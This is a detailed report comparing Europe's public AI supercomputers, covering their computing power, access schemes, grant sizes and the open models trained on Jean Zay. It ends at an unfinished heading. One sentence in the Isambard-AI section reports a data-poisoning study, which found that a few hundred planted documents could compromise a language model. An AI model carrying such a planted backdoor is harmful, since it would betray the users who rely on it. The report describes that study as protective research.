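# Jean Zay compared with JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and Isambard-AI: Europe's public computers for AI

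## What are the five machines, and how much AI computing power does each have?

Jean Zay is the French state's main supercomputer for research on artificial intelligence. It is in Orsay, south of Paris, and is named after a French education minister of the 1930s. Four other publicly funded machines in Europe do similar work: JUPITER in Germany, Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and Isambard-AI in the United Kingdom. Jean Zay is the smallest of the five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used. LUMI, for example, is seven times as powerful as Jean Zay's newest part by one measure and three times by another.

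A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, called nodes, on a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. A node in these five machines usually holds four GPUs. GPUs, originally graphics chips, now do most of the arithmetic in AI training because they can carry out many thousands of multiplications at once. NVIDIA made the GPUs in four of the machines, and AMD made LUMI's. NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations, from 2017, 2020 and 2022, and LUMI's MI250X dates from 2021. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the GH200, a module that joins one general-purpose processor to one GPU of the H100 generation. Each GH200 counts as one GPU here, and so does each MI250X, although software lists it as two.

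Computing centres allocate time in GPU hours, each meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. The amount of computing in a GPU hour depends on the chip. An H100 can do about eight times as much AI arithmetic in an hour as a V100.

### Who runs them, and what they are for

Jean Zay belongs to GENCI, the public body that buys France's national supercomputers and allocates time on them. IDRIS, a computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, runs it. Its oldest parts date from 2019, and it has been used for both simulation and AI since then. Its fourth extension, which opened in May 2025, shifted it firmly towards AI. The extension added 1,456 H100s and quadrupled the machine's peak speed, according to GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025.

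JUPITER is much bigger. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre runs it on a research campus in western Germany, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) dates its inauguration to 5 September 2025. Its budget of about €500 million covers purchase and some years of operation. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, pays half, and Germany pays the other half. EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) describes it as a machine for both large simulations and AI.

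LUMI and Leonardo are older general-purpose science machines that opened in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. EuroHPC also co-funded them. LUMI cost about €200 million, and the Finnish centre CSC operates it in Kajaani. EuroHPC owns it, and a consortium of eleven countries hosts it (LUMI, 2025). It has served more than 4,600 projects in 40 fields of science, according to LUMI (2026). Leonardo, in Bologna, cost about €240 million, which EuroHPC and the Italian research ministry shared. The Italian computing consortium CINECA operates it.

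Isambard-AI is the only one of the five machines designed for AI from the start. The University of Bristol hosts it, and the British government paid £225 million for it. It went live in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here's how it ranks globally* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the time from concept to operation at under two years, compared with the usual three to five for machines of this size. The technical profile *Isambard AI* describes a first phase of 42 nodes, which ran earlier, and a main system of 1,320, with four GH200s in each node.

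### Two ways to measure speed

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year by their scores on Linpack, a test in which each machine solves a huge system of linear equations. The score is the number of arithmetic operations the machine performs per second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Climate and physics simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

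Training a language model doesn't require 64-bit precision. Rounding errors in a single weight matter little when there are billions of weights and training keeps correcting them, so developers do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Modern GPUs have special circuits for this that are several times faster than their 64-bit ones. The 16-bit peak is therefore the more useful figure for AI. It is the maker's stated speed for one GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs, which gives a theoretical ceiling that no real program reaches.

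NVIDIA often doubles its chips' speed figures by assuming "sparsity", which means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights in that pattern, so the figures here leave sparsity out. They are 989 teraflops for the H100 and the GH200 (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), 312 for the standard A100 and 125 for the V100. AMD gives 383 for the MI250X. Leonardo has a custom A100 with 124 active compute units instead of the usual 108, and scaling 312 up in proportion gives about 358.

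| Machine | GPUs | Linpack score (petaflops) | TOP500 rank, November 2026 | 16-bit peak per GPU (teraflops) | 16-bit peak in total (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23,536 GH200 | 1,000 | 5th | 989 | 23.3 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 216.5 | 15th (inferred) | 989 | 5.39 |
| Leonardo, without its 2026 upgrade | 13,824 custom A100 | 241.2 | 13th (inferred) | 358 | 4.95 |
| LUMI | 11,912 MI250X | 379.7 | 11th (inferred) | 383 | 4.56 |
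| Jean Zay, H100 partition | 1,456 H100 | 52.2 | below 50th | 989 | 1.44 |
| Jean Zay, older GPUs | 416 A100 and 1,832 V100 | – | – | 312 and 125 | 0.36 |

JUPITER ranks fifth, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and the top ten did not change between June and November (TOP500, 2026). LUMI, Leonardo and Isambard-AI held places 11 to 13 in the June list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). Since then, the Korean machine HANGANG has entered at 12th, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), and the American machine Lux at 14th, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That leaves 11th, 13th and 15th for the three European machines, unless an older system has improved its score.

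Jean Zay's H100 partition fell from 27th on the TOP500 list in November 2024 to 49th in June 2026, though its score did not change, according to TOP500's *Jean Zay H100*. The top 50 now requires 55.8 petaflops, by ServerNews's figures, and Jean Zay has 52.2.

The GPU counts can be checked using the number of "cores" that TOP500 publishes for each system, which counts every compute unit of a GPU as a core. A Leonardo node has 32 processor cores and four GPUs of 124 units each, for a total of 528. Dividing the listed 1,824,768 cores by 528 gives exactly 3,456 nodes, or 13,824 GPUs. The same calculation for JUPITER, with 204 cores per GH200, gives exactly 23,536 modules, which EuroHPC rounds up to "approximately 24,000". For Jean Zay, it gives exactly 1,456 GPUs.

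LUMI and Isambard-AI ran Linpack on slightly less than the full machine. LUMI's entry works out to 11,664 GPUs. Isambard-AI used 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes (92.5%), according to *Isambard AI*. At the same rate per node, the full machine would have scored about 234 petaflops, slightly less than Leonardo.

### Why the order changes

JUPITER ranks first and Jean Zay last on both Linpack and 16-bit peak performance. On Linpack, LUMI is second, Leonardo third and Isambard-AI fourth; on 16-bit peak, those three are in the reverse order.

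LUMI scores 7.3 times as much as Jean Zay's H100 partition on Linpack but has only 3.2 times its 16-bit peak, because the two use different chips. AMD designed the older MI250X with scientific simulation in mind and gave it a lot of 64-bit hardware. In the Linpack runs, each of LUMI's GPUs managed about 33 teraflops, close to the roughly 36 from each of Jean Zay's H100s. At 16 bits, the MI250X has only 39% of the H100's peak. The 16-bit ratio is the better guide to which machine trains language models faster, though it leaves out memory, network and how well the software suits the chip.

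Headline "AI exaflops" are a worse guide than either measure. NVIDIA advertises 21 exaflops of AI performance for Isambard-AI, and the usual figure for JUPITER is 40, about twice as much. JUPITER has more than four times as many modules, of nearly the same type, so the two figures cannot be comparable.

Divided by its number of GH200 modules, Isambard-AI's figure implies 3.9 petaflops per module. The only entry close to that on NVIDIA's specification sheet is 3.96 petaflops, the peak for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. JUPITER's figure of 40 exaflops implies 1.7 petaflops per module. The closest entry is 1.98 petaflops, which is the peak both for 8-bit numbers without sparsity and for 16-bit numbers with it, so we can't tell from this which one was used. Either would give about 47 exaflops for the whole machine, not 40. By Isambard-AI's convention, JUPITER would have about 93 exaflops. For 16-bit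 numbers without sparsity, JUPITER's peak is 23.3 exaflops and Isambard-AI's is 5.4.

GENCI gives Jean Zay's power as 125.9 petaflops, but the machine's Linpack score is 52.2. GENCI's figure seems to be the theoretical peak of the entire machine. Both figures are 64-bit, so precision doesn't explain the gap. NVIDIA gives the H100 a 64-bit peak of 67 teraflops, which makes 97.6 petaflops for Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s. The A100s add 8.1 and the V100s 14.3, bringing the total to 120, and the CPUs can plausibly supply the other six.

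The TOP500 entry covers only the H100 partition and lists its peak as 71.4 petaflops. That figure is low most likely because TOP500 uses the chip's advertised clock speed, while NVIDIA's figure of 67 teraflops per chip assumes the highest speed the chip can briefly reach. On the test, the partition achieved 73% of its listed peak, or 52 petaflops. The gap between GENCI's 126 petaflops and this result therefore comes from older hardware outside the partition, optimistic clock speeds and the ordinary difference between peak and measured performance. Neither number is much use for AI training, because the H100s' 16-bit peak is about eleven times GENCI's figure.

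The sum also suggests that GENCI still counts the V100s as part of the machine, and they do appear to be in place. In the same annual report, published in 2026, Antoine Petit, the head of CNRS, writes that the 2019 partitions, which contain the first V100s, need to be prepared for replacement. But V100s are of limited use for language models. They lack hardware for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers now train in, and combining them with H100s in one training run would leave the faster chips idle while the slower ones finished. The H100 partition's 1.44 exaflops is therefore the fairest single figure for the computing power Jean Zay can apply to a large model.

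### How long would it take to train a model?

Exaflops are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into days. The usual estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token, which are about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, then about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation but is good enough for comparing machines.

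Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of text, a modest size by current standards, takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12), or 1.26 × 10^23 operations. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs, so a well-tuned run might reach 40% of the 16-bit peak. For Jean Zay's H100s, 40% of 1.44 exaflops is 5.8 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, the training would take about 219,000 seconds, or two and a half days.

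Isambard-AI would need about 16 hours, Leonardo 18, LUMI 19 and JUPITER just under 4. The 40% is a generous assumption for a run across a whole machine, particularly JUPITER, because GPUs spend more time exchanging results when more of them share a job. A 7-billion-parameter model is also too small to keep JUPITER's 23,536 GPUs busy.

A project rarely gets a whole machine, so GPU hours are a more practical unit. Training the same model takes about 88,000 GPU hours on H100s or GH200s, 229,000 on LUMI's MI250Xs and 244,000 on Leonardo's A100s. It would take two weeks on 256 of Jean Zay's H100s, or 58 days on 64. Grants can't be compared by GPU hours alone, because 100,000 hours would cover the whole training run on H100s but only about 40% of it on Leonardo's A100s.

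### What is on order

France's next big machine is Alice Recoque, which will be Europe's second exascale system after JUPITER. EuroHPC awarded the contract to the French manufacturer Bull in 2025, and both GENCI and EuroHPC JU expect the machine in 2027. It will be at the TGCC, a computing centre of the atomic energy commission CEA, and not at Jean Zay's site, though both are south of Paris. Petit calls it essential to prepare for the replacement of Jean Zay's 2019 partitions, but he describes the budget as highly uncertain and gives no date. For now, the H100 extension has to handle most of Jean Zay's workload.

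Leonardo has already received its upgrade. The new partition, LISA, has 166 servers with eight GPUs each, 1,328 in all, and cost €50 million including installation and operation. EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) announced its opening on 11 June 2026, with user access to follow that summer, and LISA first appeared on the TOP500 list in November. It has almost as many GPUs as Jean Zay's H100 partition. If they are at least as fast as the H100, as one would expect of a machine ordered in 2025 specifically for AI, LISA adds at least 1.3 exaflops at 16 bits. That would move Leonardo past Isambard-AI into second place among the five. CINECA is also deploying an AI system from Dell and the Italian firm E4 under the Italian project IT4LIA.

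LUMI is due to get a successor for AI, LUMI-AI, in Kajaani, and LUMI's operators expect the current machine to run for a couple more years. LUMI's GPUs are already less than half as fast at 16-bit calculations as the H100, which is itself no longer new.

TOP500 lists Britain's latest addition as a 2026 University of Cambridge machine with AMD's recent MI355X GPUs and a Linpack score of 34.8 petaflops. Another TOP500 entry names it Sunrise and places it in Culham, near Oxford. Its core count implies 72 nodes and 576 GPUs. AMD gives the MI355X a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 petaflops without sparsity, so the whole machine's peak is about 1.4 exaflops. Sunrise has well under half as many GPUs as Jean Zay's H100 partition and scores a third less on Linpack, but its 16-bit peak is about the same.

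## Who gets time on them for AI, and how much?

A GPU that runs all year supplies 8,760 GPU hours, so Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s can supply about 12.8 million a year. JUPITER can supply 206 million GH200 hours, Leonardo 121 million A100 hours, LUMI 104 million MI250X hours and Isambard-AI 48 million GH200 hours. Maintenance, breakdowns and gaps between jobs reduce the hours available, but these maximums are still useful for judging the size of a grant.

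Because the chips differ in speed, Leonardo's yearly supply equals only about 44 million H100 hours at peak 16-bit speed and LUMI's about 40 million, both less than Isambard-AI's 48 million. Leonardo's new LISA partition adds 11.6 million hours on recent GPUs. Jean Zay's older A100s and V100s add nearly 20 million hours, equal to only about 3 million H100 hours.

Who gets time depends mostly on who paid for the machine. France controls all the time on Jean Zay, and Britain controls all the time on Isambard-AI. On JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI, EuroHPC and the host each control a share.

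### Jean Zay

Time on Jean Zay is free. According to GENCI, allocations last a year and are renewable, and in return a project must do open research and publish at least once by the end. Companies, including startups, can apply on the same terms if they have a SIRET number, which identifies a business site in France, but they can't use the machine for work they want to keep secret.

GENCI offers three routes to computing time. One of them, dynamic access, is open all year and gives up to 50,000 GPU hours. Getting it takes a few clicks and a few days, according to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, and PhD and master's students can apply too. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 88,000 H100 hours, more than one dynamic allocation provides.

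Regular access is for anything larger. GENCI takes these applications twice a year, and only research staff, including postdocs, can apply. Independent scientists review the applications, and awards can reach several million hours.

Strategic access, the newest route, is for projects that need a large part of the machine at once. It is available only on the H100 partition and provides hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over two or three months. Using half a million GPU-hours in three months would keep about 230 H100s running continuously, or about a sixth of the partition. A committee approves projects that it considers important for French sovereignty. While GENCI was still designing the selection process, it tried the route on six projects from the regular round, including one from the voice-AI startup pyannoteAI and one from the software company Linagora.

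GENCI also gave ten projects early access to the H100s in 2024 and 2025 to test the new partition under heavy load. These "Grands Challenges" used more than 3.8 million H100 hours, equal to 30% of a year's supply.

In the annual report, Jean-Yves Berthou of Inria, the French computer science institute, says AI accounts for 76% of the GPU hours used across all of GENCI's machines, including Adastra in Montpellier. GENCI counted 1,693 AI projects on Jean Zay and Adastra in 2025. Companies ran 12% of the projects on GENCI's GPUs and used 21% of the hours.

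GENCI reports a much higher company share for the H100 partition, at 70% of the hours, or around 630,000 a year. These numbers are hard to believe, because 630,000 hours is only 5% of what the partition can supply, and GENCI also reports that a single company, LightOn, used 800,000 H100 hours in 2025. The 21% figure for all GPUs seems more reliable.

Demand is well above supply, though it's unclear by how much. In the annual report, Pierre-François Lavallée, the director of IDRIS, puts demand at two to three times capacity, while Antoine Petit of CNRS writes that requests are approaching five times capacity. GENCI's review of AI use also gives a factor of five. None of the three sources explains how its figure was calculated.

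GENCI's totals fit the lower figure better. Projects requested 171 million GPU hours on its machines in 2025. GENCI allocated nearly 100 million V100-equivalent hours to AI projects, 80% of the total, so it must have allocated about 125 million in all. But projects under its AI committee used only 36 million of the 74 million hours they received. If other fields used a similar proportion, and if the 171 million is also in V100-equivalent hours, requests came to nearly three times actual use. The ratio for the H100s alone could still be closer to five.

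Marjorie Bertolus, who chairs GENCI's evaluation committee, writes in the same annual report that the vast majority of requests succeeded. If demand was even twice capacity, that was possible only if most requests were small or GENCI reduced the large ones.

### JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI

EuroHPC manages up to half of the time on Leonardo, LUMI and other machines of their class, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The rest belongs to the host country or consortium. JUPITER's time is probably divided the same way, because EuroHPC and Germany each provided half of its funding. The federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia shared the German half equally, according to Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025). JUPITER's early-access programme was also split almost evenly, with 18 German flagship projects and 15 from EuroHPC,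 according to Bode (2025) in *European Exascale Era*.

The hosts allocate their share of computing time through national calls. In Germany, the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an association of the three national centres, runs the main calls. The national routes at Jülich are open to researchers at German universities and research institutions, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Apply for computing time*. The Gauss Centre also opened a competition for AI projects in January 2025, offering about 15 million GPU hours on JUPITER, according to AIwire (2025). That is 7% of JUPITER's yearly supply and more than all of Jean Zay's H100s can provide in a year.

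A French team would normally need a partner in the host country to get any of that time, but it can apply directly for EuroHPC's half. Applicants from all EU and associated countries are eligible. For its older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including France and the United Kingdom. If EuroHPC controls half of JUPITER, its share of the three machines is equivalent to about 145 million H100 hours a year, eleven times what Jean Zay's H100s supply. French AI researchers compete for that share with researchers from the rest of Europe, and with climate scientists and physicists.

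EuroHPC has one call for AI in science and three for AI in industry. The industrial calls are part of its AI Factories, a programme of support centres built around its supercomputers. Its Extreme Scale call is for very large projects of any kind. The sizes in the table come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from IT4I, a Czech supercomputing centre. A node hour is one hour's use of a whole node, so it equals four GPU hours on these three machines.

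| Call | For whom | Size of award | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and beginners | 5,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research | 20,000–90,000 node hours (80,000–360,000 GPU hours) | 6 months |
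| Extreme Scale | Researchers, companies and public bodies | 100,000–3 million node hours (400,000–12 million GPU hours) | 12 months |

For its small industrial awards, EuroHPC aims to decide on Playground applications within two working days and Fast Lane applications within four, with no competition between applicants. Large Scale applications go through expert review twice a month. According to LUMI, small and medium-sized firms pay nothing, but other companies pay for what they use. Industrial AI projects can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of time, according to the ADR Association (2025). That works out at no more than 15% of a whole machine.

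The last 2026 deadline for the science call is 11 December. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), reviewers judge excellence, impact and the quality of the plan, and successful projects get access within a month. The call's largest award, 360,000 GPU hours, could train the 7-billion-parameter example on Leonardo with about a third left over. The call covers Leonardo and LUMI but not JUPITER, which researchers can apply to use through the Extreme Scale call. That call had deadlines in April and October 2026, according to LUMI. Its review takes about six months.

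Even when a call is open, the machine an applicant wants may be full. According to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories*, an entry in a grants database, EuroHPC stopped making new Large Scale awards on LUMI's GPUs in 2026 because of high demand, and Leonardo was unavailable under the science call that spring. EuroHPC JU told applicants that JUPITER's GPU partition was still closed in May to Development Access, a EuroHPC route for small projects that write and tune code.

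### Isambard-AI

Users get time on Isambard-AI through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the British government's programme for public AI computing. AIRR opened with two standard routes, according to SETsquared's *Applications open for Bristol's Isambard-AI* (2025). The Gateway route gave researchers in British universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU hours. The Rapid Access route gave small and medium-sized British firms up to 20,000.

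These are small awards. Ten thousand hours would keep one node of four GPUs busy for three and a half months. That is plenty for adapting an existing model but only 11% of what the 7-billion-parameter example needs. Bigger projects must go through competitive calls, where AIRR considers merit, likely impact and fit with national priorities, according to the University of Bristol.

Companies can also get time on Isambard-AI through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund for British AI firms. The firms it backs get dedicated access to the machine as part of their funding, along with help from the Bristol engineers who run it. The university doesn't give the size of these allocations in GPU hours. One firm, Doubleword, has used the machine to work on running language models faster and more cheaply.

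The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also uses Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes two of the institute's projects. In one, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted documents in a model's training text. A few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers expected. The other studied how descriptions of AI in the training text affect a model's later behaviour.

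Isambard-AI supported 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs*. The university puts the number of users at "close to 4,000". Projects averaged at most 48,000 GPU hours each, even if the machine was never idle. The university says every call so far has attracted more demand than AIRR could meet, but doesn't give a ratio like the French ones.

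### The largest awards

The largest allocations listed for any of the five machines are for two Italian language-model projects on Leonardo, but the unit, node hours, is almost certainly wrong. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* lists 7 million node hours over 12 months, and EuroHPC JU's *Velvet* lists 4 million over three months. Leonardo's 3,456 nodes can supply only 7.6 million node hours in three months, so Velvet would have needed 53% of the machine, more than EuroHPC's entire share.

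Minerva 2's award looks just as odd, because it alone would account for almost 5% of the node hours EuroHPC had awarded on all its machines since 2021. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026) puts that total at 145 million node hours, shared among 2,334 projects.

The unit is more likely to be GPU hours, because the durations of the Velvet and Minerva 2 awards both match the Large Scale call, which counts in GPU hours. If so, Velvet had 13% of Leonardo for three months and Minerva 2 has 5.8% for a year. But both awards would then exceed the 2.4 million GPU hours that IT4I gives as the maximum, so the unit could be a smaller one, such as processor-core hours.

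| Machine | Yearly supply (million GPU hours) | Largest known AI award (GPU hours) | Share of yearly supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, H100 partition | 12.8 | 800,000 (LightOn) | 6.3% |
| Leonardo, without LISA | 121.1 | 7 million (Minerva 2, unit uncertain) | 5.8% |
| LUMI | 104.3 | 3 million (HPLT) | 2.9% |
| JUPITER | 206.2 | 15 million (German AI competition, all winners together) | 7.3% |
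| Isambard-AI | 47.7 | 20,000 (limit of the Rapid Access route) | 0.04% |

The last two rows aren't comparable with the others. The JUPITER figure covers several projects, and some projects on Isambard-AI have certainly received far more than 20,000 hours, since teams have trained language models on it.

HPLT, a European project that uses LUMI, builds multilingual text collections and language models. OpenEuroLLM, a related project building open models for Europe's languages, got half as much time, with 1.5 million GPU hours for a year, or 1.4% of LUMI's supply. It won these hours through a Finnish call rather than from EuroHPC, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025), and planned to use them for small-scale experiments before training its main models.

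LightOn received fewer hours than these projects, but its 800,000 hours were on H100s. Measured by peak 16-bit performance, OpenEuroLLM's 1.5 million hours on LUMI equal about 580,000 H100 hours, and HPLT's 3 million equal about 1.2 million. Minerva 2 would have about 2.5 million H100 hours, three times as much as LightOn. Jean Zay can therefore give a company as much computing as a large European project gets on LUMI, but only by setting aside a much larger share of the machine.

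EuroHPC's competitions are starting to offer more computing time than Jean Zay could match. An earlier one, the Large AI Grand Challenge, offered up to four winners 2 million GPU hours each on LUMI or Leonardo, according to Data Phoenix. Its successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, gives a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, which plans an open model with more than 400 billion parameters.

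EuroHPC hasn't converted the 2.5% into GPU hours. Axner counts 30,324 GPUs in its working machines in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way, mostly JUPITER's. A 2.5% share of the total is about 1,436 GPUs, or 12.6 million GPU hours over the year. If EuroHPC meant 2.5% of only its own share of the time, the figure would be around half that. With 12.6 million GPU hours, one project would get almost as much as Jean Zay's whole H100 partition can supply.

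## Which open models were trained on Jean Zay?

The best-known open model trained on Jean Zay is still BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that came out in 2022 and took more than a million GPU hours to train. The open language models that teams have since trained on the H100 partition are much smaller, with 350 million to 23 billion parameters. But they were trained on far more text, and the largest probably took more computation to train than BLOOM.

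### BLOOM

BLOOM came from BigScience, an open research collaboration that began with an award from GENCI of computing time on Jean Zay. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, founded BigScience with researchers from the French language-technology community. More than 1,200 people eventually registered and hundreds contributed directly, according to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*. They wanted to give the public a model that was comparable to those large companies kept to themselves and wasn't mainly English. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

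BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, three times as many as the 7-billion-parameter example. The run used 1,082,990 A100 GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged 99 teraflops, or 32% of its 16-bit peak.

In their fastest configuration, the GPUs each reached 156 teraflops, exactly half their peak. The average calculated with the 6 × parameters × tokens formula is lower partly because the run lost time. One or two GPUs failed each week, and a software bug and full disks stopped training for 5 to 10 hours at a time. The formula also leaves out calculations that GPUs repeat to save memory, which the 156 teraflops probably includes, as speed figures like this often do.

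The total GPU-hours also seem to include spare GPUs. BigScience trained on 384 GPUs in 48 nodes and kept four more nodes in reserve, for 416 GPUs in all. The run lasted about three and a half months, which is how long 416 GPUs would have needed to use that many hours, whereas 384 would have needed nearly four months. Jean Zay has exactly 416 A100s, so BigScience appears to have had the whole A100 partition to itself. Its run used 30% of the GPU-hours the partition can supply in a year.

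A model this big doesn't fit on one GPU. At 16 bits, BLOOM's weights alone fill about 350 gigabytes, and each A100 had 80. BigScience split the work in three ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism cuts a single layer into pieces and puts each piece on a different GPU.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different groups of layers on different GPUs, which pass their results along.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different slices of the text and synchronises them after every step.

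The team had earlier tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay's V100s, but the training broke down beyond recovery. Le Scao and colleagues suspected that the cause was the V100's 16-bit format, in which large numbers overflow because its range is narrow. The problem went away on the A100s, which support bfloat16, a format with a much wider range.

BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, very few by later standards. BigScience had planned a single pass through its collection, which held about 341 billion tokens. During the run, researchers at DeepMind published scaling laws, which estimate the best balance between model size and training text. By their estimates, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 3.5 trillion tokens for a model of BLOOM's size. It was too late to shrink the model, so BigScience repeated 25 billion tokens and then ended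 training. By the same estimates, its computing budget would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, three times as much text as BigScience had collected.

The final run produced only 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and test runs and evaluation accounted for most of the rest. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing time, the whole project used the equivalent of almost 3 million A100 hours.

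Anyone can download BLOOM free of charge, although its licence has 13 restrictions on use. A Finnish team later continued its training on LUMI.

### Lucie-7B

Lucie-7B was one of the ten Grands Challenges that tested the new H100 partition. Linagora led the work with OpenLLM-France, a consortium of companies and public research bodies. Hunter (2026), in *OpenLLM France*, reports that Lucie-7B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, of which 2.3 trillion were unique. BigScience's 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM was trained on about a ninth of that total.

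More than 30% of the text was French, and the rest was English, German, Spanish, Italian and computer code. Linagora also built a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to balance the five languages. A tokenizer designed for English tends to break French words into more pieces, which makes French text slower and more expensive to process. The consortium published the training data, the training code and the weights, including intermediate weights saved during training.

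Training Lucie 7B took about three months and 574,564 H100 hours, according to Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. That is equivalent to running about 260 H100s continuously for three months, and it was 15% of the hours that the ten Grands Challenges used.

Lucie-7B is the same size as the 7-billion-parameter example and was trained on the same amount of text, so it would have needed about 88,000 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed. It used more than six times as many, with each GPU averaging 61 teraflops of useful work, about 6% of its peak.

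Failed runs and restarts may account for many of the hours, because the partition was new and GENCI expected early users to put up with instability. Linagora may also have spread a fairly small model over too many GPUs. The software is unlikely to be the main reason, since Linagora used Megatron-DeepSpeed, and BigScience got about a third of peak performance from the A100s with the same framework.

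Léobet and colleagues estimate Lucie-7B's emissions at 21 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, including a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. BLOOM's final run produced about 81 tonnes on a similarly broad count. Lucie-7B's estimated emissions per GPU hour are half BLOOM's, partly because they assume much cleaner electricity, at 21.7 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour compared with 57 for BLOOM.

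### The Luciole models

Linagora and its partners followed Lucie with a family of models called Luciole. GENCI describes three models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, trained through its strategic access route. But the project's own site, OpenLLM France, offers them in sizes of 1, 8 and 23 billion. The partners probably enlarged the largest model after GENCI received its information.

All three models were trained on about 5 trillion tokens. The text for the two smaller models was 42% English, 30% French and 9% code. The rest included six other major languages, mathematics and a little text in regional languages such as Breton, Corsican and Tahitian. Training began with about 3 trillion tokens of varied text. The next 1.5 trillion were higher in quality and had more mathematics and code, and the last half trillion included examples of instructions and reasoning.

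OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* reports that training the 8-billion-parameter model took 237,036 H100 hours, on 128 to 256 GPUs. The model combines the usual transformer layers with Mamba layers, which need less memory for long documents because they carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as attention does. A final training stage extended the maximum text length from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens.

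Training the smallest model took 41,962 H100 hours, according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base*. The consortium also used Jean Zay to turn the 8-billion-parameter model into an assistant. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes two rounds of training on example instructions, the first with written-out reasoning and the second without, then a round that taught the model which of two answers people prefer.

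| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) | GPU hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1,082,990 (A100) | 32% |
| Lucie-7B | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 430 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 574,564 (H100) | 6% |
| Luciole-1B | 1.3 billion | 5 trillion | 3,800 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 41,962 (H100) | 26% |
| Luciole-8B | 8.1 billion | 5 trillion | 620 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 237,036 (H100) | 29% |
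| Luciole-23B | 23 billion | 5 trillion | 220 | 6.9 × 10^23 | about 675,000 (H100, estimated) | 29% (assumed) |

Luciole-8B needed almost twice as much arithmetic as Lucie-7B but took less than half the GPU hours. The team had switched to NVIDIA's NeMo framework by then. Hunter also lists 8-bit arithmetic, which can double an H100's speed, for the two larger models, although the model card for Luciole-8B gives its precision as bfloat16. 8-bit arithmetic can't explain much of the improvement, because Luciole-1B was almost as efficient and Hunter doesn't list it for that model. More experience and a more stable machine probably helped too.

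Training Luciole-23B took about 1.8 times as much compute as training BLOOM. If the training was as efficient as Luciole-8B's, it used about 675,000 H100 hours, equal to 5% of the partition's yearly supply.

### Pleias and the other Grands Challenges

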